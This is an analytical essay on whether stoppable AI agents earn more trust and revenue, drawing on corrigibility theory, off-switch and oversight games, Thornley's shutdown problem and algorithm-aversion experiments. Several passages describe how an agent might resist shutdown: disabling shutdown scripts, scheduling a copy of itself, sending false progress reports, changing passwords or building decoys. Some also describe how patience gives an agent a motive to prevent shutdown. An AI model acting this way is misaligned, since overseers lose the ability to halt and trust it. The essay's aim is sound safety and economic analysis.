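# Do AI agents that can be reliably stopped earn more trust, wider deployment and more revenue?

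## The two claims, and what "stoppable" means

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps. It reads files, runs commands, looks at the results and chooses the next step itself. OpenAI's Codex, for example, writes and runs code and can also operate the apps on a user's computer. The more an agent is allowed to do on its own, the more labour it saves and the more damage it can do before anybody notices. Some people therefore think an agent that users can reliably stop will earn its maker more, because customers will trust it with more. Others think customers mostly want the job done and will pay for whichever agent does it with the least fuss.

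Suppose that an online retailer wants to restructure its production database, the live copy of its orders, stock and customer accounts. An agent could do the work overnight, when few people shop and one engineer is on call. Whether the retailer should let it change the live data with nobody watching depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how soon the engineer would learn of one, whether the agent would halt when she told it to, and how much the retailer could restore from backup afterwards. A reliable halt might persuade the retailer to allow it. Or the retailer might barely think about halting, look at how the agent did on a test copy last week, and care mostly that it won't stop at 2 a.m. to ask a question when nobody is awake to answer.

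The retailer's deployment trust is how much it in the end lets the agent do. One can measure it by the permissions the retailer gives, how long the agent works unattended and the stakes of the task.

### Halting, asking and undoing

A stoppable agent ("shutdownable" in the theoretical literature) halts when an authorised person tells it to, and does nothing to prevent or delay the halt. A stop control is the means of halting it, such as a key, a button or revoking its access. An interruption is a halt that a person starts while the agent is working.

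The second half of that definition is important. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has studied the problem for over a decade, describes the desired system as one that lets people press the button and doesn't tamper with the code that the button activates. MIRI's researchers came to regret the button example because they cared about the wider problem of building an AI that keeps accepting correction, but the failures they list also apply to stopping an agent. An AI might remove the machinery that lets people correct it, manipulate people into giving the answers it prefers, or work out early where the corrections would lead and then ignore people who say they made a mistake. In the retailer's case, the engineer's key might kill the agent's process at once, but the job would still continue if the agent had earlier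 scheduled a second copy of itself to finish it. The agent might also have sent false progress reports, so that she never used the key.

Even if an agent is honest and its stop key works perfectly, someone has to press the key in time, so the control is worth little to a customer who never learns that there is something to stop. The detection rate is the share of an agent's harmful actions that someone notices in time to stop them. At 3 a.m. it may be close to zero.

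People often run stoppability together with three other things.

An approval prompt asks a person to allow one action before the agent takes it. Codex asks before it operates each new app on a Mac, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026), and the user can mark an app as "Always allow" to end the prompts for it. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without a person approving each action. OpenAI's Codex documentation includes a full-access option called `--yolo`. OpenAI's account of running Codex safely describes an intermediate setting, in which a second AI process receives the planned action and the recent context. It approves low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given enough authorisation. Any other action stops the work. These settings need not affect the stop control, so a user can turn off every prompt and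 still have a working stop key.

In a self-initiated pause, the agent stops on its own to ask a question or seek confirmation. This can look just like an approval prompt on screen, but an approval prompt is triggered by a rule in the product's settings, whereas the model pauses when it judges that something is unclear. A model can therefore pause too often or too rarely whatever the settings are.

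Stopping an agent doesn't undo the changes it has already made, and a half-restructured database may be worse than either the old one or the new one. The retailer can protect itself with a backup or a transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies either in full or not at all. Whether a firm accepts an agent might therefore depend more on the quality of its backups than on how quickly the agent stops.

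The word "corrigible", which often appears in these debates, means more than "stoppable". In a podcast episode that Wilbin summarises, the researcher Max Harms uses it for an agent that obeys the people in charge in careful, low-impact ways and also reports, without being asked, what might be going wrong. A customer might well want an agent that obeys a stop order but find the unrequested reports tiresome.

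### Two axes

How often an agent pauses by itself can vary independently of whether it halts when told. The table shows each combination for the retailer's overnight job.

| | Pauses by itself often | Pauses by itself seldom |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts when told** | The agent asks about every ambiguous column, and stops at once when the engineer presses the key. | The agent works through the night without a question, and stops at once when the engineer revokes its access. |
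| **Does not halt when told** | The agent asks about every ambiguous column, but carries on with the current batch after the stop order. | The agent works through the night without a question, and disables the script that would have shut it down. |

The claim for stoppability is about the rows of the table. It holds that customers will give more trust, work and money to an agent that can be reliably stopped (top row) than to an equally able one that can't (bottom row). The usual reply, that people choose agents that get on with the work, is about the columns. MacRumors describes Codex's `/goal` mode as keeping an agent at work toward a milestone for hours or days. That mode is for customers who want the right-hand column, but its existence isn't evidence of which row they want.

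So the two claims can both be true, and both imply that the market would move toward the top right cell. They conflict only if the reply also includes the claim that customers don't care which row an agent is in, or that making an agent stoppable tends to move it into the left-hand column. The second is plausible, because training that teaches a model to defer to people could easily teach it to check in with them more often too.

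### The alignment tax, and whether it can be negative

An alignment tax is the extra cost, or lost performance, of making an AI system safe compared with an unsafe alternative. It can be researchers' time, computing, a later release or worse results, and worse results are fairly easy to convert into money. For example, if a safe model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match an unsafe model's single try, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100 per cent. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe system. At the other extreme, making the system safe removes all of its usefulness, and a developer can only choose between an unsafe system and none.

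The share of training effort needed to keep agents stoppable may be small now and still grow. Suppose, as an illustration with guessed rates, that each time the length of task agents can handle doubles, the training needed to keep them stoppable also doubles, while total training grows by half. After ten doublings of task length, stoppability's share of training effort would have risen by a factor of (2/1.5)¹⁰, or about 18. A developer that devotes 0.2 per cent of its training effort to stoppability today would then devote about 3.5 per cent. That is still manageable, though the result depends heavily on the two guessed rates.

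A negative alignment tax is the case in which a safety property makes a system worth more than the alternative. In 2024, a narrower version of the idea gained advocates, who held that a system might be more capable because of its alignment. Their main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI*, an early 2025 essay from AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research, points out that researchers developed RLHF to make models less toxic and dangerous, and that the leading laboratories adopted it because it made the product better. The essay also cites ten recent papers in which a technique that could arguably be called "alignment" improved performance. In one, a small model that corrects a larger model's answers made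 them more helpful as well as more honest. In another, feedback on each step of a calculation improved mathematics scores.

Other alignment researchers have disputed the term on two grounds, and both objections seem to me-free readers of the evidence worth keeping in view.

The first objection is about dual use. A developer can have an agent check, before it acts, whether an action will work, whether it will hurt someone, or both. Checking both takes a little longer than checking only whether the action will work, so the safety check still slows the agent slightly, even if the technique as a whole improved it. The same objection applies to RLHF, since raters who rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harm might well produce a model that many customers like better, because refusals annoy people. Defenders of the term answer that some techniques that began as safety work may prove so useful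 that even a developer who cares only about profit has to adopt them, and that this deserves a name. Perhaps it does, but the objectors are right about the comparison. To learn whether stoppability pays, one has to compare an agent with the same agent without stoppability, rather than a polished product with a raw model.

The other objection is that safety work can make products more useful without making safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Every dollar spent on safety might improve this year's product, yet a safe version of some far more powerful system could still be ten years away and a dangerous version five. Strong sales of stoppable agents today would therefore be good news only about today's agents.

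None of AE Studio's ten papers tests whether a model halts on command, and none measures sales. For a stop control the argument has to take a different route, because a key doesn't make an agent cleverer. It has to work through what the customer permits. Say that an ordinary agent completes 95 per cent of its tasks and a customer trusts it with 100 of them, while a stoppable agent completes 93 per cent and the customer trusts it with 130. The stoppable agent finishes about 121 tasks against 95. It pays a tax on performance and earns it back in deployment trust. (The figures are invented, and whether customers really hand over the extra 30 is the whole dispute.)

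### The case that stoppability pays

The general commercial claim is common. AE Studio's essay argues that aligned AI becomes the competitive choice once more reliable and trustworthy decisions have commercial value. It compares aligned AI to solar power, which fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30 and now attracts buyers who have no interest in the climate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the usual example of a company acting on such a view. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Time in *Inside Anthropic* that the way the company competes can start a "race to the top" on safety. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* credits that emphasis with helping the company, then worth $183 billion, win over big business. That is evidence about a general reputation for safety, and a stop control is at most a small part of what large firms are buying. They may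 also prefer Claude because it is good at their work.

A more specific argument is that if developers did no training for stoppability, agents might start to disable shutdown scripts in ordinary use, or change a user's password so that he couldn't shut them off by hand. The public and business customers would be furious, and the developer would lose sales but gain examples of real failures to train against. On this view, the market already pushes developers toward stoppable agents, at least until people can no longer follow what the agents are doing. This is a good argument that customers would reject agents that resist being shut off, but it doesn't follow that they would pay more for a very reliable off switch than for a fairly reliable one.

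### The case that customers want the job done

According to The Decoder, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told an audience of developers that he had resolved not to give Codex full access to his computer, but gave in after two hours because the agent seemed to do reasonable things. He expects other users to give in too. He worries that because agents are so convenient and fail so rarely, people may slide into trusting them before the security exists to justify it, even though some failures could be catastrophic.

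He doesn't mention a stop control. He came to trust the agent because it seemed competent over a couple of hours. If most customers are like him, a developer who wants more deployment trust should spend its money on agents that make fewer mistakes and ask fewer questions. OpenAI's automatic approval process is one such investment. Customers hope never to use a stop control and can hardly test one before buying. If every seller offers one that seems to work, none of them can charge more for it. A careful customer also has substitutes. The retailer can limit the agent's permissions or rehearse on a copy, and rely on its backups for the rest.

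Amodei told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in an interview that Fortune (2026) covered, that Anthropic is under great commercial pressure and makes it "even harder for ourselves" through its safety work. Anthropic sells safety, so he has every reason to say that safety is profitable, which gives the admission some weight. It isn't decisive, because he was speaking of all the company's safety work, not just the ability to stop agents, and a cost this year could still lead to a larger return later.

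### What each claim predicts

If reliable stopping earns agents more trust, deployment and revenue, we should expect customers choosing between equally competent agents to give the one that stops more reliably wider permissions, longer unattended runs and riskier tasks. Buyers should ask about stop controls before they sign, and some should pay more for better ones. When an agent ignores a stop order and the news gets out, its customers should cut its permissions or leave, reacting more strongly than they would to an ordinary mistake of the same size.

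If customers only want the job done, the permissions they give an agent should depend on its completion rate and convenience, and improving the stop control should have almost no effect. Stop controls should appear in contracts mainly where a regulator or an insurer insists on them. After an incident, customers are likely to complain but keep using the agent much as before, provided it is still the best at the work.

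Users often switch off approval prompts, which fits both views, though people often cite it for the second. These users may have stopped caring about control, or they may feel safe because the stop key still works. To find out which, researchers would need to vary how reliably the key works, keep the agent's competence and how often it pauses fixed, and see whether people still let it run.

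## What theory predicts about delegating to an agent one can stop

Economists and computer scientists have both modelled the decision to delegate work to someone or something that one can stop. Most of their models concern how the agent will behave. This section starts with the simpler question of what a stop control is worth to a customer like the retailer if the agent always halts when told.

### When a stop control pays

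Let p be the probability that the agent fails during the overnight job, say by deleting orders it should have moved. A failure that runs until morning costs the retailer L. If the engineer stops it, she still has to repair a half-restructured database, which costs a smaller amount, l. She notices a failure in time with probability d, the detection rate, and her monitoring costs m whether or not the agent fails.

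Without the control, failures cost the retailer p·L on average. With it, they cost p·[d·l + (1 − d)·L], plus m for the watching. The control therefore adds value when

p·d·(L − l) > m.

In an invented example, a successful job is worth 100, the agent fails one time in twenty, and a failure that isn't stopped costs 3,000. Without a stop control, the agent is worth 95 − 150 = −55 per job on average. With one, suppose the engineer stops four in five failures, each stopped failure costs 100, and watching the agent costs 10 per job. The average failure then costs 680, and the agent is worth 95 − 34 − 10 = 51 per job.

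| Loss if a failure runs on (L) | Detection rate (d) | Agent's worth without a stop control | Agent's worth with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.8 | −55 | 51 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | −55 | −50.5 |
| 350 | 0.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 85 | 79 |

At a detection rate of 0.8, the retailer breaks even when the worst-case loss, L, is 350. Below that, the stop control is an ordinary alignment tax. On the job with a worst case of 200, for example, the retailer pays 10 for watching the agent and saves 4. Above 350, the tax is negative because the control saves more than it costs.

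In the row with a detection rate of 0.1, the control passes the test because it saves 14.5 and costs 10, but the agent still loses about 50 a night, so the retailer should not use it. The engineer would have to catch about 45 per cent of failures before the agent was worth running.

At d = 0.8, the control raises the value of using the agent from −55 to 51. The control is worth only 51 to the retailer, because without it the retailer could leave the agent off the job and get zero. Without the control, the retailer should use the agent only where a runaway failure would cost less than 1,900. With it, the limit rises to 8,100. If stoppability does bring a developer more revenue, much of it should come from jobs between those two limits, which customers would otherwise keep for their staff.

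The stop control becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more competent. On the 3,000 job, watching costs more than it saves once the agent fails less than about 0.43 per cent of the time. The customer may then give the agent riskier work, which raises L and makes the control worthwhile again, or may just stop watching. Altman seems to have lowered his estimate of p after two hours with Codex, but that is little evidence, because an agent that fails one time in twenty still gets through ten jobs without a failure about 60 per cent of the time.

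The calculation so far assumes that the agent always halts when told. If it halts only with probability r, the saving becomes p·d·r·(L − l). On the 3,000 job, raising r from 0.9 to 0.99 is worth about 10 when the engineer catches 80 per cent of failures, and about 1.3 when she catches 10 per cent. A very reliable off switch can therefore be worth noticeably more than a fairly reliable one, but mainly to customers who are good at noticing failures.

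The engineer can also stop an agent that was working properly. If she does this on 5 per cent of good runs, and each time the retailer loses the finished job and must pay for a repair, the break-even loss rises from 350 to about 590.

### The off-switch game

Human mistakes matter for another reason if the agent can influence whether it halts. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked in *The Off-Switch Game* when an agent that could disable its own off switch would have a reason to leave it working.

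Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot moves first and is considering an action that may be good or bad for the human. It can act without consulting her. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do well by the human's standards, but only she knows what the action is worth by them. The robot has only a probability distribution over that value.

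Suppose a robot assigns a 60 per cent chance to an action being worth 100 to the human and a 40 per cent chance to it being worth −80. Acting at once is worth 60 − 32 = 28 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 60, a gain of 32, because she will allow the action if it is good and press the off switch if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better whenever the robot believes the action could be either good or bad for her. The gain comes from the information in her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would do at least as well by picking the better of acting and switching itself off.

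If the human chooses wrongly with probability q, waiting is worth 60 − 92q, and the robot does better to bypass her once q passes about 35 per cent. For a robot that starts out 95 per cent sure that the action is good, the threshold is about 4 per cent. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

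Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

σ²·E[π′] − |μ|·Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has a lot to gain by waiting for her decision if it is unsure and she judges well, but it has a reason to bypass her if it is confident and her decisions are erratic.

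The paper also considers a designer who programs the robot for a customer whose tastes she knows only roughly. The robot is most valuable to the customer when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If the designer makes it more uncertain than that, it is more likely to wait and its usefulness falls, more steeply when it has more actions to choose among. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this as evidence that letting people turn systems off will probably reduce the value those systems can generate. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the finding as a fine balance, in which a robot that is too certain has less incentive to allow the switch and one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

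That is a theoretical case for a positive alignment tax, but only a weak argument against the claim that stoppability pays. In the example, the human gains the 32 from the robot's waiting, since the robot's payoff is hers, and there is a tax only when the designer makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The customer in the game also already has the robot and never decides how much work to give it, so she can't reward it for being stoppable by giving it more.

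The result is also hard to apply to a stop control because the robot has to announce its plan and wait to keep the switch usable, which is really a self-initiated pause. The game does not model an agent that works through the night and halts the moment the engineer revokes its access. The theorem does not show how to train a language model to act like this robot, and it depends on the human's decision being the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might do best to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

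### Acting or asking, many times over

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent on a long job that repeatedly chooses between acting and waiting, with an overseer who can't check everything. At each step, an unmodified pretrained agent proposes an action, and a control layer around it either "plays" (carries the action out) or "asks". At the same time, the human chooses either to trust or to oversee. She can intervene only if the layer asks and she has chosen to oversee, in which case she can substitute another action or shut the system down.

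If the layer plays, she cannot intervene. Overman and Bayati rule out overrides to represent work where forcing a halt is too costly or infeasible. Their game has no stop control in the usual sense, so safety depends on how well the agent chooses when to pause. This may be fairly realistic for a retailer whose engineer is asleep at 3 a.m.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which more autonomy for the agent can't hurt the human. Write each player's long-run payoff as a shared part, Φ, plus a private part that depends only on what the other player does. Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to playing at some step. Its private part depends only on the human's behaviour, which hasn't changed, so the whole gain must come from Φ. The human shares Φ, so she gains as much, unless her private part falls. An "ask-burden" assumption excludes this: it holds that she gets no direct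 benefit from hearing more questions. (It would fail for a customer who wants each question on file for her auditors.)

The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. But then the theorem shows little more than that whatever helps one player helps the other. A developer and its customers also don't automatically share a reward. The authors present the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, which seems the right way to read them.

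Overman and Bayati also give an upper limit on the useful work lost to such oversight. If each correction loses at most ε compared with letting the agent carry on, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the limit is a hundred times ε. The bound covers a shutdown only if shutting down is nearly as good as continuing. That usually won't be true when the retailer's database is half-finished, so the guarantee is much more useful for a correction than for a halt.

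They tested the game with language models playing both the human and the agent. The tasks came from 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools on vague instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock without a clear guest list. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones, in scenarios it hadn't trained on. This is some evidence that an agent trained to defer won't ask about everything. However, the experimenters had marked which steps were risky and built the penalties into the reward, and the model playing the human never got tired or bored. The result shows that two models can learn to coordinate when someone has already set the penalties, but not whether a developer could set them for a customer's real database.

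A follow-up, *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), models a human and an agent who each have information the other lacks. In this model, the agent can warn the human by asking a question. If its asking is a credible signal, she revises her beliefs before she corrects the agent. Otherwise, she relies on her prior beliefs. An agent that asks at every step would presumably give her no such signal, which is another reason for customers to want fewer questions.

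### What the economics of vetoes carries over

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over decisions. In their model, a boss and a subordinate can each put effort into finding out which project is best. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because she might choose something worse herself. A boss with too much to oversee approves nearly everything, and so loses effective control even though she still has the right to decide.

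A boss who keeps that right gets less initiative from her subordinate. The subordinate gets a private benefit b, such as better career prospects, when his own project goes ahead. He puts effort e into finding out about projects until (1 − E)·b equals the disutility of a little more effort, where E is the chance that the boss becomes informed. The more closely she looks, the more likely she is to overrule him, so he makes less effort.

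Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation," which closely resembles a stop control. The subordinate starts without approval, and the boss can evaluate the work later and stop it at some loss. She stops it only when letting him continue would do her serious harm. The losses of initiative and control both fall between those under full delegation and those under prior approval.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss who keeps a veto usually does worse than one who delegates fully, unless her interests and the subordinate's conflict severely. This is probably because a subordinate who fears a veto adjusts his proposals to what will pass. By contrast, Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, finds that a veto beats delegation however far the two sides' interests diverge, as long as it leads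 the subordinate to drop poor proposals he would otherwise carry out, and such proposals are likely enough.

The discouragement effect mostly doesn't apply to software. An agent gets no career benefit from its projects, and it doesn't put in less effort after being overruled. The developer and the customer set how much computing it spends on a task. Nor does anyone have to offer it authority to get it to take the job, which is the other reason Aghion and Tirole give for delegating. They contrast their model with cases such as embezzlement, where everyone knows in advance which actions are wrong and closer monitoring improves behaviour. Deleting a customer's orders is much more like embezzlement than like choosing an unpopular project.

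Dessein's warning may still apply in a weaker form, because training on people's approvals could teach a model to write proposals that people approve. The benefit Marino describes requires an agent that anticipates the veto, and not every agent will. The problem of the overloaded boss, though, applies fully to AI agents. One engineer may have fifty agents running, each producing work faster than she can read it, and her formal right to stop any of them won't help much if she approves everything by default.

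So the main economic argument against keeping a veto is weak for AI agents, and contingent delegation seems to serve the customer well. But these models also assume that the subordinate stops when the boss overrules him.

### Patience and the cost of staying stoppable

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a reason to expect that agents become harder to keep stoppable as they become more useful. An agent is patient to the extent that it will give up something now to get more later. Any agent that does a long job needs some patience. The retailer's agent, for example, has to spend an hour reading the old database before it produces anything.

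Thornley imagines an agent whose goal is to discover facts. To be of much use, it should be patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts in the second period to finding 50 in the first. Suppose that somebody will press its shutdown button after the first period unless it spends that period preventing this. If it leaves the button alone, it finds 50 facts and shuts down. If it interferes, it finds none in the first period and 101 in the second. If it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or idles for a period first, the patience that makes it useful also leads it to interfere. It gives up 50 facts to keep running, and a perfectly patient agent would give up as many as 100 to find 101 later.

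The theorem behind the example covers agents whose preferences are complete (they can rank any two outcomes or count them as equal), transitive, and unaffected by which other options are available. It also assumes that the agents care only about how much they achieve in each period and when shutdown comes. In some cases, such an agent will accept a loss to prevent shutdown or, if it prefers shutdown, to cause it. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept.

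Customers who want long unattended runs need a patient agent, but a more patient agent would give up more to avoid being shut down. A developer may therefore have to spend more to keep each more capable model stoppable, though Thornley doesn't estimate how much more. The benefit of stoppability also grows, since an agent that works for a week can do more damage than one that works for an hour. The theorem doesn't show whether the spending or the benefit grows faster.

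Language-model agents may not have preferences as orderly as the theorem requires. Thornley sees this as an opportunity. Developers could try to train agents that violate one of the theorem's conditions, for example agents that lack any preference between shutting down early and late. He also considers making agents impatient, but that makes them less useful. After what he calls a cursory look, he finds no condition that an agent could clearly violate while remaining both useful and stoppable.

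### Can buyers tell?

Even if a developer makes an agent that can be reliably stopped, customers have to be able to see that it can be. This is fairly easy for a weak agent. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is stoppable because it almost certainly doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't prevent them from doing so. The retailer can approximate this by denying its agent access to the shutdown script, then pressing the key on a test copy to see whether everything halts.

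It is much harder with an agent that could interfere but has learned not to. A developer might train an agent in a setting where it can block access to the button, and lower its reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, the agent reliably leaves the button alone. Thornley points out that it could still get round the button in a way the training didn't cover, such as building a decoy. The developer can train against each trick, but nobody can currently tell whether the agent has then acquired a general aversion to interfering or only an aversion to those particular tricks. Nor can anyone tell whether the aversion is strong enough to hold when the agent has an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

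If the developer can't tell whether an agent will obey a stop order, the retailer can't either. On the 3,000 job with d = 0.8, an agent that obeys is worth 51 and one that ignores the order is worth −65, because the retailer pays for monitoring and gets nothing back. The retailer should therefore run an agent of unknown type only if it thinks the chance of obedience is above 56 per cent. The price it will pay also depends on that belief, so a careful developer bears the extra cost but earns no more than a careless one, just as a sound used car sells for no more than a faulty one when buyers can't inspect the engine.

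Reputation and certifiers or insurers whom buyers trust would help. Without them, customers will probably reward the parts of stoppability they can test in an afternoon, such as killing a process or revoking a password, and neglect the agent's dispositions. Those controls may be enough as long as agents can't get around them.

### Harm to other people, and harm nobody sees

The retailer counts only the losses it bears. Suppose a runaway failure does 3,000 of damage, but 2,800 of it falls on shoppers whose addresses leak. For the retailer, L = 200, so it runs the agent without a stop control, because adding one would cost it 6 a night. The shoppers would gain 112 a night from the control. With these figures, the retailer won't buy it unless it bears at least about 12 per cent of the damage, through lawsuits, lost business or otherwise. This is the usual argument for liability rules, and it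 applies with some force to stop controls because the most dangerous failures often spread beyond the customer using the agent.

The commercial incentive also depends on people knowing what their agents do. Overman and Bayati borrow the idea of "passive" loss of control from the International AI Safety Report. People lose control this way when they come to trust an agent too much, or when its decisions become too many or too complex to oversee, even if the agent never resists them. Both problems lower d in the break-even condition, so the control loses value. Customers who notice this should pull their agents back from high-stakes work.

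They may well not notice. A retailer that believes it would catch 80 per cent of failures, when it would really catch 10 per cent, expects to make 51 a night on the 3,000 job but loses 50.5. If the agent deletes a database, the retailer will discover its mistake by morning. If the agent causes a slow leak or gradually corrupts the accounts, the retailer may keep it running for months, and the developer will receive no complaints that would give it a reason to improve. Monitoring software could keep d up more cheaply than an engineer can, but the customer would then have to know how often the software misses failures. Experiments have to establish what value of d a customer can count on, and the theory gives no reason to assume that it is high.

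## What experiments show about people who can override, stop or approve a machine

For about a decade, psychologists have offered people a machine that makes good but imperfect forecasts, varied how much control they keep over it, and counted how many use it. Other researchers have measured whether people who have control catch the machine's mistakes. On the whole, a little control makes people much more willing to use a machine, but they are poor at noticing when it has gone wrong.

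### People who can adjust a forecast

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) is the closest causal test of the claim that giving people control over a machine leads them to use it. The same researchers had earlier found that people will often rely on a forecasting model they know nothing about, but tend to return to human judgment after seeing the model make mistakes, even if they have also seen it beat the human. They called this algorithm aversion. It matters for agents because any agent that does enough work will eventually fail in front of its customer.

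In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a standardised mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. Accurate estimates earned them up to $5. Everyone learned that analysts had built a statistical model for the task and that it missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. The researchers then randomly varied the terms on which people could use the model. Some had to accept all 20 of its forecasts unchanged or else rely entirely on their own. Others could use the model and shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, or use it and overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. (A further group saw every forecast and could do as they liked with it, so they had no choice to make.)

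Only 32 per cent of participants chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, compared with 76 per cent when they could adjust each forecast a little and 73 per cent when they could overrule half of them. Participants with some control also made smaller errors and earned more, because more of them used the model, which forecast better than they did.

The second experiment, with 816 people online, tested how much control people need. Of those who had no control, 47 per cent chose the model. The share rose to 71 per cent among people who could shift each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71 per cent among those limited to 5, and 68 per cent among those limited to 2, even though a shift of 2 percentiles hardly matters when the forecast is typically off by 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues can't rule out that people were slightly sensitive to the limit, but cutting it from 10 percentiles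 to 2 made no detectable difference. On average, people who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by 5, and those who could move it by up to 2 moved it by 1.3.

These experiments are good evidence that people hand more work to a machine when they keep some control over it. They are less encouraging for a developer that hopes to sell a very reliable off switch. If customers treat stop controls the way participants treated adjustments, a control that appears to work will earn most of the available trust, and the expensive work of making an agent obey it in every situation will add little. That is a large extrapolation, because the size of a permitted adjustment differs from the chance that an order takes effect. A customer who heard that her agent ignores one stop order in ten might react strongly. The experiments did not test this, since the model accepted every permitted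 adjustment.

A third experiment tested what people do after using a model and seeing it err. In a first round of ten forecasts, half of the 818 participants had to accept the model's forecasts, and the rest could adjust them, either by up to 10 percentiles or freely. They then learned how far off they had been and chose a method for ten more. Only 11 to 19 per cent chose to rely wholly on their own forecasts. Of those who could adjust the model's forecasts in the first round, 30 per cent chose to accept them unaltered in the second, compared with 12 per cent of those who could not.

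So having control for a while seems to have made some people readier to give it up. This fits the explanation that users switch off approval prompts because they began with control, saw the agent do well and relaxed. But the gap could also have arisen because the people without control made no forecasts of their own in the first round. They had not learned how inaccurate they would be, and may have overrated themselves when they chose.

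People also want control when they rely on other people. In a supplementary experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised people's use of another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and their use of the algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

### Replications, and what people do with their control

The main result has held up fairly well on a different task. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues had 280 people predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. When people could not change the model's predictions, 51.1 per cent chose to use the model, compared with 73.9 per cent when they could shift each prediction by up to 50 bicycles. The researchers registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to select a favourable result afterwards.

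About half the participants also saw plots explaining how each factor affected the model's predictions. Of those who saw the plots, 63.9 per cent chose the model, against 60.2 per cent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants may not have studied the plots, and a sample of this size could miss a small effect. Still, the result gives a developer some reason to work on letting customers intervene before working on explaining the agent's reasoning.

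*The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) distinguishes outcome control, where people can appeal or modify a model's predictions, from process control, where they have a say in how the model is built. People were more willing to use the result when they could choose which algorithm the developers would train, but not when they could change the inputs. Giving people both process and outcome control worked no better than giving them either alone. If the same holds for agents, a stop key, which is a kind of outcome control, might add little to the confidence of a customer who has already chosen the underlying model.

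Cheng's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the later version of the study, tried to replicate the earlier work. Its results "partly confirm" the benefit of outcome control but also show problems of reproducibility. The experiments ran on two websites where people take surveys for small payments. The direction of the effect seems fairly safe, but we can't assume that other people or settings would show the same jump from 32 to 76 per cent.

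The effect also depends on what people would use instead of the machine. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave 292 people the same test-score task, but let them choose between an algorithm's forecasts and another person's, which they were told were equally accurate on average. When people could not change the forecasts, they preferred the algorithm 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust the forecast they received, they preferred it 7 percentage points more often. This increase is not directly comparable with the much larger effect that Dietvorst and colleagues found, because people could adjust the human's forecasts too. The 7 points therefore measure only how far the option to adjust favoured the algorithm over a person.

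More worryingly, people who had this control made the forecasts worse on average. The typical error was 18.0 percentiles, up from 17.4 when nobody could adjust the forecasts. People weren't just approving what they were shown, since they changed 63 per cent of the forecasts. But they were slightly less likely to step in when a forecast was badly wrong, adjusting 60 per cent of the least accurate quarter of forecasts and 64 per cent of those with smaller errors. When they did adjust a bad forecast, they moved it by less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the monitors did not work as an emergency brake.

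The monitors could hardly have picked out the worst forecasts, because those were for students whose scores were surprising given the nine facts in their profiles, and the monitors saw only those nine facts. An overseer who has only the same information as the machine has no good way to tell its large errors from its small ones. The retailer's engineer would be in the same position if she saw only the agent's own progress report. She would do better with a separate source of information, such as a count of the orders in the database before and after each step.

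The machine's answer can also sway the person who is supposed to check it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants and received advice from a supposed AI system either before or after making their own judgment. Incorrect advice affected their decisions.

These experiments suggest that control benefits customers mainly when they would otherwise refuse the machine. In the laboratory study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people without control often turned down a forecaster that was better than they were, and lost money. Sele and Chugunova's participants were going to receive a forecast either way, so their adjustments could only make it better or worse. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a stop control is worth most on jobs that customers would otherwise keep for their staff.

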